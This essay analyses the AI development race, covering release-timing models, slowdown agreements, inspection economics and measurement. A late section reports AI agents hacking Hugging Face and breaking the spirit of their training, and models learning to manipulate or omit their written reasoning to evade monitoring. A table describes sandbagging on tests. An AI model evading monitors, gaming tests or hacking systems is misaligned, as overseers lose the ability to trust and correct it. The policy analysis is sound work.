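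This could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions to move faster. A rule that binds everyone would save them from a race they don't want. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that one company can sometimes slow its rivals by making a credible commitment to caution. The companies in Gan's model respond less. If one of them slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

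Competition can also make companies release products too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies, each with a technology that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it first and release it in a second period. A company that releases a safe product first keeps a share *k* > 1/2 of the later market.

Suppose that testing reveals any danger and that both periods count equally. A safe product earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 2.5, and each product has a 30% chance of being unsafe. Releasing a product untested earns an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.05 in the first period. The companies' combined profit is highest if both test first. If there is a 60% chance that both products are safe, going first adds 0.6 × (*k* − 0.5) to a company's later profit. If both release at once, they split the market, which halves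 each one's first-period loss.

| Later share of the company that goes first | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 58.3% | Both release early, whatever each expects of the other |
| 54.2% to 58.3% | Each releases early only if it expects the other to |
| Below 54.2% | Both test first |

Choi and colleagues call the middle case a race driven by "fear of missing out". It works like the two-developer game in the first section. Reliable news that a rival was still testing could prevent an early release in this case, but would make no difference in the top row.

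Companies may instead wait too long to release a product when their own tests are poor. If their technologies are similar, one company's release gives the other evidence about its own product's safety, so each hopes the other will go first. As the chance of danger rises, the typical problem changes from releasing too early to waiting too long, until the risk is so high that waiting is best for both. The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. This is plausible for a faulty chatbot, but not for published weights or an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

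### Is it a race at all?

Some critics think that talk of a race creates much of the pressure it describes. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. But they noted that companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers.

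The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race to the Moon ended when someone landed there, but AI competition has no such endpoint. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that a race needs a clearly defined goal, and notes that nobody speaks of a "GDP race". CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* raises the question of how anyone would measure who is ahead.

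Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI developers lose their leads as rivals learn their methods. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also learn from rivals' papers, hire their staff and train on their models' answers. Anthropic says it found three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Leads in some other technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, are much easier to keep because these technologies depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy.

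Leaks do not necessarily calm a race. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) shows that a lead can either discourage or encourage the side that is behind, even with the same firms and the same prize. The effect depends on whether the leader's extra effort makes the other side's effort more or less productive. A leader's leaked discoveries make a follower's research more productive, which could keep the follower in the race.

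Developers still face pressure when the race has no finish line, because falling prices hurt a company that stops improving its models. Arbel and Tokson accept that normal competitive pressure would continue without the race metaphor. They mainly dispute the claim that the United States must beat China regardless of the consequences.

There is good evidence that companies use the claim that the US is racing China to get what they want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading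 AI through the economy.

The contest between companies may be real even if the one between governments is largely a story. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that the chief executive of China's Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critique that calls the American–Chinese race largely a fiction but says there is a race to AGI, mostly among American companies. The critique of race talk is therefore stronger against arguments for deregulation than against the economic models, in which companies compete for customers and profits.

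### A lead that could widen by itself

People who expect a decisive lead reply that past leaks are a poor guide, because AI will soon do the research that improves AI. Transformer reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sees AI as a decisive strategic technology on which "the free world's very survival" depends. Choi and colleagues describe a commercial version, in which a company with better internal models improves its next model faster and gradually widens its lead over competitors.

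Arbel and Tokson answer that self-improvement would create a lasting lead only if it brought exponential gains, and that returns in technology usually diminish. They expect chips and electricity to become the limits, and rivals to catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves.

Gan's equations show how both sides could be partly right. Suppose a rival follows the leader's exact path three months behind. When the rival enters the takeoff period, the leader is 4% of the way through it, measured by capability. When the leader finishes, the rival is only 49% of the way through, because progress speeds up near the end. The gap in capability has grown twelvefold, but the rival still finishes three months later. The lead is decisive only if the leader can use those three months to stop the rival or to secure the market permanently.

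The near-simultaneous proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 are weak evidence that neither had pulled far ahead by then, and they can't rule out one doing so later. The belief that a developer could gain a decisive advantage may affect behavior before anyone can test it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that worry about such an advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners. In a mathematical model from RAND, the decision to speed up also depends on the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks, and the model suggests that incentives will continue to favor speed.

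### Room for several leaders

Vague measures could also slow the race. If no ranking is authoritative, several companies can tell investors and customers that they lead, and none has to rush out a model to avoid being publicly ranked second. Raman and colleagues note that a shared evaluation gives developers a common target, which may draw them into the same contest. Without one, they have more room to build on different strengths.

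Noise in the scores weakens the incentive to pursue small improvements. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models two labs competing on one noisy benchmark, where the top model gets most of the attention and contracts. In a hypothetical contest of this kind, two labs are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points. A lab that improves its model by one point raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 64%. If the standard error is 4 points, the same improvement raises it only to 57%, so the lab has about half as much to gain.

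The effect reverses for a lab that is far behind. If it trails by 10 points and the standard error is 2, improving by one point raises its chance of coming first by about 0.05 percentage points. If the standard error is 4, the same improvement raises the chance by 1.7 percentage points. Noisy scores therefore reduce some of the pressure on close rivals but give labs that are far behind more reason to keep trying.

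Having many measures can also both relieve competitive pressure and add to it. Suppose three equally good companies compete on five unrelated benchmarks. There is a 62% chance that every company comes first on at least one, so that all three can advertise a win, and the same chance that every company comes last on at least one. Real benchmarks tend to rank companies similarly, which makes both outcomes less likely. A marketing department will choose the best result, while a manager looking for threats may notice the worst, as seems to have happened in the "code reds" at Google and OpenAI. Vague measures probably relieve the pressure from investors and customers more than what managers put on themselves.

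Doubt about whether the goal is reachable may do more to restrain a race than doubt about who is ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a pause is rational for countries under a wider range of conditions when it is less certain that anyone can build superintelligence, or when the winner's advantage is smaller. By the same reasoning, a clear sign that superintelligence was near could make a pause harder to achieve.

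### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different responses to the same events.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The prize and the number of rivals drive the race | Companies keep the same pace after reliable evidence shows that a feared rival is far behind |
| Fear of missing out drives it | Companies delay releases once they have proof that rivals will wait, although the prize is the same |
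| Race talk drives it | Companies slow down when officials stop describing AI as a race, without any change in the market |
| A lead will become decisive | The leader's advantage, counted in months, grows as AI does more of the research |
| Vague measures relieve pressure | Companies shorten their testing after one ranking becomes the accepted standard |

Changes to a benchmark are the most useful events to study, because they can alter the apparent gap between models while the models stay the same. For example, Artificial Analysis's revision of its index in October 2026 made Moonshot's best model look much further behind the leader. If the prize alone determines how fast developers move, Moonshot should have tested its next model for as long as it had planned, but it should have hurried, or perhaps looked for a different market, if rankings also matter.

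One such case would prove little, since companies change their plans for many reasons. A convincing study would compare how testing times changed after several revisions at companies whose apparent position shifted and at companies whose position didn't. It would also have to separate the effect of a revision from that of new models released in the same weeks. Only the companies have the records needed for such a study.

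## Could shared measurement and outside testing ease the pressure?

A developer would risk less by slowing down if outsiders could confirm that its rivals had slowed too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts gave this as the reason AI companies wanted the US government to step in. The companies want neutral checks that hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Their proposals are clearer about who should do the checks than about what the checks should measure.

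### What an agreement has to measure

An agreement to slow down needs a trigger, a way to check compliance and a condition for resuming. The trigger is the level of ability or danger at which developers must slow down. Checking compliance means finding out what companies do with their chips and staff, which no test of a finished model can show. The condition for resuming should be that safeguards have caught up.

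*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that has all three. In 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, the United States and China pause development. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and companies train models only in audited facilities. Development restarts in 2040, a date that is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether anyone has made AI safer.

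Companies would have different reasons to distort each measurement. A company wants a high score on a leaderboard but a low one on a test that could force it to slow down. Once it has slowed down, it wants a high score on any test of whether its safeguards are good enough for it to resume.

### A trigger that two companies read differently

Suppose the leading companies had agreed to slow down once recursive self-improvement began, meaning that AI had started to build better AI. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that it was "starting to happen across the industry". That same month, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that "fully autonomous" self-improvement "is not happening today". Anthropic could have said that the condition for slowing down had been met, and OpenAI could have denied it, without either company misstating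 a fact. Amodei was describing faster progress driven mainly by AI's growing part in the work, while Lehane meant AI systems that produce their successors independently.

OpenAI's figures support both readings. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. But people still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

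Putting a number in the agreement would narrow the dispute but not end it. For example, the trigger might be that agents complete 40% of such tasks without help. If they attempted 1,000 tasks and succeeded at 500, including 240 without help, those 240 would be 48% of the successes but only 24% of the attempts. A company could then argue that it was well past the trigger or well short of it. Anthropic has had similar trouble defining its own threshold for automated research.

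AGI would be no better as a trigger. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke openly of AGI's arrival when OpenAI released Astra in September. But Astra almost certainly did not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

### The proposals of 2026

In June, Anthropic had called for systems that would let developers verify that others "have actually stopped or slowed", in a statement quoted in *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026). OpenAI had called the same month for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

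In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The statement specifies no measure, trigger, inspector or speed limit, because the signatories were complaining that such tools did not exist. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body the same month. Such a body could decide which tests count and how to run them, but common tests would limit the speed of development only if companies had to act on the results.

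Amodei's September essay goes further on inspection, proposing that outside evaluators such as METR work inside each frontier company with an employee's access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and the alignment of its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

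The essay also proposes limits on the speed of AI development, which would depend on agreements between companies and between governments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They may need government help to do this because of competition law. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei ranked the possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, testing before release, a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, and a substantial slowdown of all AI development.

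OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants to turn company safety policies into mandatory "safety bars" that developers must meet to continue development. *An Alien Mind* suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Lehane adds that governments should develop common measures of progress toward self-improvement and decide when development should slow or stop. Neither Pachocki nor Lehane specifies how high the bars should be. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

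The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these proposals with deadlines, and it doesn't limit speed. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX) signed the one-page document on September 29. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding". It commits the companies to internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). It also leaves room for future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies taking responsibility.

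Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the companies have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

Audits of this kind could still ease some of the pressure. If every company has to do the same safety work to pass, none gains an advantage by skipping it. But confirming that a company has good controls doesn't assure its rivals that the company has slowed down.

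### Four possible yardsticks

| Yardstick | How a company could game it | What rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test questions | Test the model with poor tools or little computation, or train it to fail | Very little, if testers publish only whether it crossed a threshold |
| Computing power | Use undeclared chips, or label capability research as safety work or customer service | The size of its data centers and its research effort |
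| Reports on internal models | Leave out experimental versions, or delay testing them | Which abilities are coming, and roughly when |
| AI's share of research | Redefine a task, or keep people nominally in charge | How soon it might pull ahead |

Hidden questions prevent memorization, but a company trying to stay below a trigger has easier options, such as the choice of harness. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have stayed below an 80% trigger with the standard harness and crossed it with OpenAI's own. Testers would have to work hard to get a model's best performance when its developer wanted a low score. Giving every model the same training before the test would help, if companies let testers do it. Pachocki points out that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and that it gets harder to tell how capable an AI is as it surpasses people in more ways. A fixed set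 of questions could miss the abilities that matter most.

Computing power is easier to observe because chips and power lines are physical objects. Pachocki writes that important advances in algorithms tend to accompany access to computing power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that computing power also comes from a narrow supply chain, which gives governments leverage over developers. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that governments could restrict data centers' use of electricity and water.

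A limit on computing power has to be severe to have much effect. In Gan's model, a developer that quadruples its research computing only doubles its pace, so halving the pace requires cutting research computing to a quarter. The limit must also be an absolute amount rather than a share of the company's total. Suppose a company devotes 50% of its chips to capability research and agrees to cut this to 12.5%. If its total computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, after a year it will have as much research computing as it had before the cut. Better algorithms would weaken even an absolute limit, because they get more progress out of the same chips.

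Reports on internal models would address hidden capability most directly. But a company that writes its own reports decides which models are worth reporting. Anthropic described its unreleased Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions, and a less open company could use the same description to justify reporting nothing. Embedded evaluators would make omissions harder, but they would also see trade secrets, and a rival might worry about one evaluation firm having staff in both companies. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that independent auditing would remain "company-controlled" until companies made firm, public commitments.

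The share of research done by AI comes closest to what Amodei and Pachocki fear, but a small error in it can hide a large change in speed. If AI does a share *s* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*).

A share of 90% makes research 10 times as fast, and a share of 95% makes it 20 times as fast, so a dispute over five percentage points could be a dispute over whether research has doubled in speed. A company could also lower its reported share by having people approve steps that they no longer understand. An accurate figure would be the most sensitive of the four to publish, because rivals could tell from it that a company was about to move far ahead of them.

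### Why an agreement has a clock

A slowdown that inspectors can verify today may be impossible to verify safely two years later, even if nobody has cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* explains why with a model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both pause capability research but keep installing chips, which also serve customers and safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months, but because of diminishing returns, research capacity (the pace of research the chips could support) doubles only every year.

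If the follower secretly restarts on the first day of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is twice its original lag because 81% of its progress at the start comes from the spread of the leader's ideas, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If it waits a year before cheating, it has more chips and needs 8.6 months. After two years it needs 5.7 months, so the leader has less than half as long to discover the breach and respond, even though the capability gap hasn't changed. In this model, inspectors have to get faster as the pause goes on to keep the risk from rising, whereas an earlier section treated the detection lag as fixed.

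Gan then works out how much inspection would deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 3.2 if it cheats and nobody finds out in time. It gets 1.0 if both race, which is also what a cheater gets if the other side catches it and restarts. If *q* is the chance of catching a cheater in time, cheating gains nothing when

1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *q* to be at least 32%. If inspectors find cheating at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A shorter window *w* therefore requires a higher *m*, and inspections cost each country 27*m*. Once the cost brings the payoff from the agreement below 1.0, both countries would rather race.

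| Months into the pause | Months a cheater needs to catch up | Inspection rate needed (*m*) | Payoff after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. If the leader needs two months to restart its program, the agreement lasts 10.9 months.

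Close rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original inspection cost. By the same reasoning, an agreement among the leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart, would need quick and cheap inspection from the start.

The terms of an agreement could help it last longer. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the agreement to 25.5 months. Limiting new data centers would address the cause directly, because the window for cooperation shrinks only while research capacity grows. The blog Continuations argues that even a coarse agreement would cause a significant delay, since self-improving AI depends on massive additions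 of capacity. Such a limit would also leave companies with fewer chips to serve their customers.

The general argument is more reliable than the dates, because Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs as illustrations. With a 75% risk of catastrophe from full-speed development, the figure Gan uses elsewhere in the model, the leader would at first fear a race too much to restart development after catching a cheater, and the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 25% risk, it would last about three days. The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In its main scenario, a leader that lost its place would still finish first after restarting on schedule at month 36, so this assumption holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

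A 32% chance of detection may not satisfy a nervous government either. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require an inspection rate of 0.19, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. The inspection cost also leaves out what inspectors might reveal. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can threaten a country's security.

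### Do common rules protect the leaders?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set both the standards and the pace. He particularly dislikes Amodei's idea of exempting frontier companies from competition law so that they can coordinate. Both Gomez and the companies he criticizes have a commercial interest in the matter. Lehane replies that the rules should apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier, and that public standards would reduce concentration of power because those companies now largely set their own.

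An exemption for small developers addresses the complaint about cost, but not the one about who writes the rules. The form of the speed limit matters too. If every company has to halve its speed, a challenger six months behind the leader needs 12 months to reach the leader's present position, so its lag doubles. If the rule instead holds back only the most advanced models, the challenger can continue at full speed and catch up in six months. Gomez's objection is therefore much stronger against a limit on every company, which the leading companies also have more reason to prefer. Altman has said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, which removes one argument for letting the companies negotiate limits in private.

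### Passing a safety test without being safe

A developer can train a model to pass a safety test just as it can train one to answer benchmark questions, and the result can be narrow. In an example from Pachocki, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of their training. They would have scored well on a test of that rule alone.

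One defense is to keep some evidence out of training. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before acting, and OpenAI monitors it for signs of bad intentions. The company rewards models for results but tries not to reward or penalize the reasoning, so that training gives them no direct reason to hide anything in it. An outside tester could apply the same principle by keeping its methods secret from developers. However, Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on this monitoring, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out. If that continues, developers could find it harder to prove they are ready to resume just as their models become more dangerous.

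Embedded evaluators offer another defense because they can examine how a company trained a model as well as how the model behaves in a test. With access to the training records, they would notice if the company had trained the model on material resembling the safety test. This makes them more useful for checking safety than for ranking companies.

### How much to publish

Better measurement could also make a close race worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that close rivals cut more corners when they know their positions and a small lead is decisive. Testers could avoid much of this by giving scores only to a regulator and publishing only whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies would then know that a rival was below the threshold, but not how many months away it was.

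Such a threshold could become a milestone. If the first company to reach it has to slow down, everyone learns which company got there first, and investors may treat the restriction as proof of a lead. Slowing all the companies at once, without naming the one that reached the threshold, would reveal less about who is ahead.

### Rivals outside the agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection that China won't pause is partly an objection to slowing down alone, and Gan's model gives some support to both sides. If only the leading country pauses, it can do so for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That pause lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries pause for 12 months. The leader can't safely pause alone for longer, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish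 can end the danger from both. If the follower's program continues anyway, the risk after the joint 24-month pause is 79%.

Some rules that slow companies at home would do harm if a foreign rival kept racing. One rule in the model slows development whenever the estimated danger reaches a ceiling. Another makes researchers use AI models that are some months old, much like the waiting period Amodei has proposed for powerful new models. The first rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The second lowers the leader's risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%. Both cause most of their delay near the end, when the systems are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. A rule that gives 5% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety throughout spreads the delay more evenly and reduces the global risk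 to 41%. A government that expects some rivals to stay outside its rules therefore has more reason to regulate how companies divide their computing power than to wait for a dangerous result before slowing them down.
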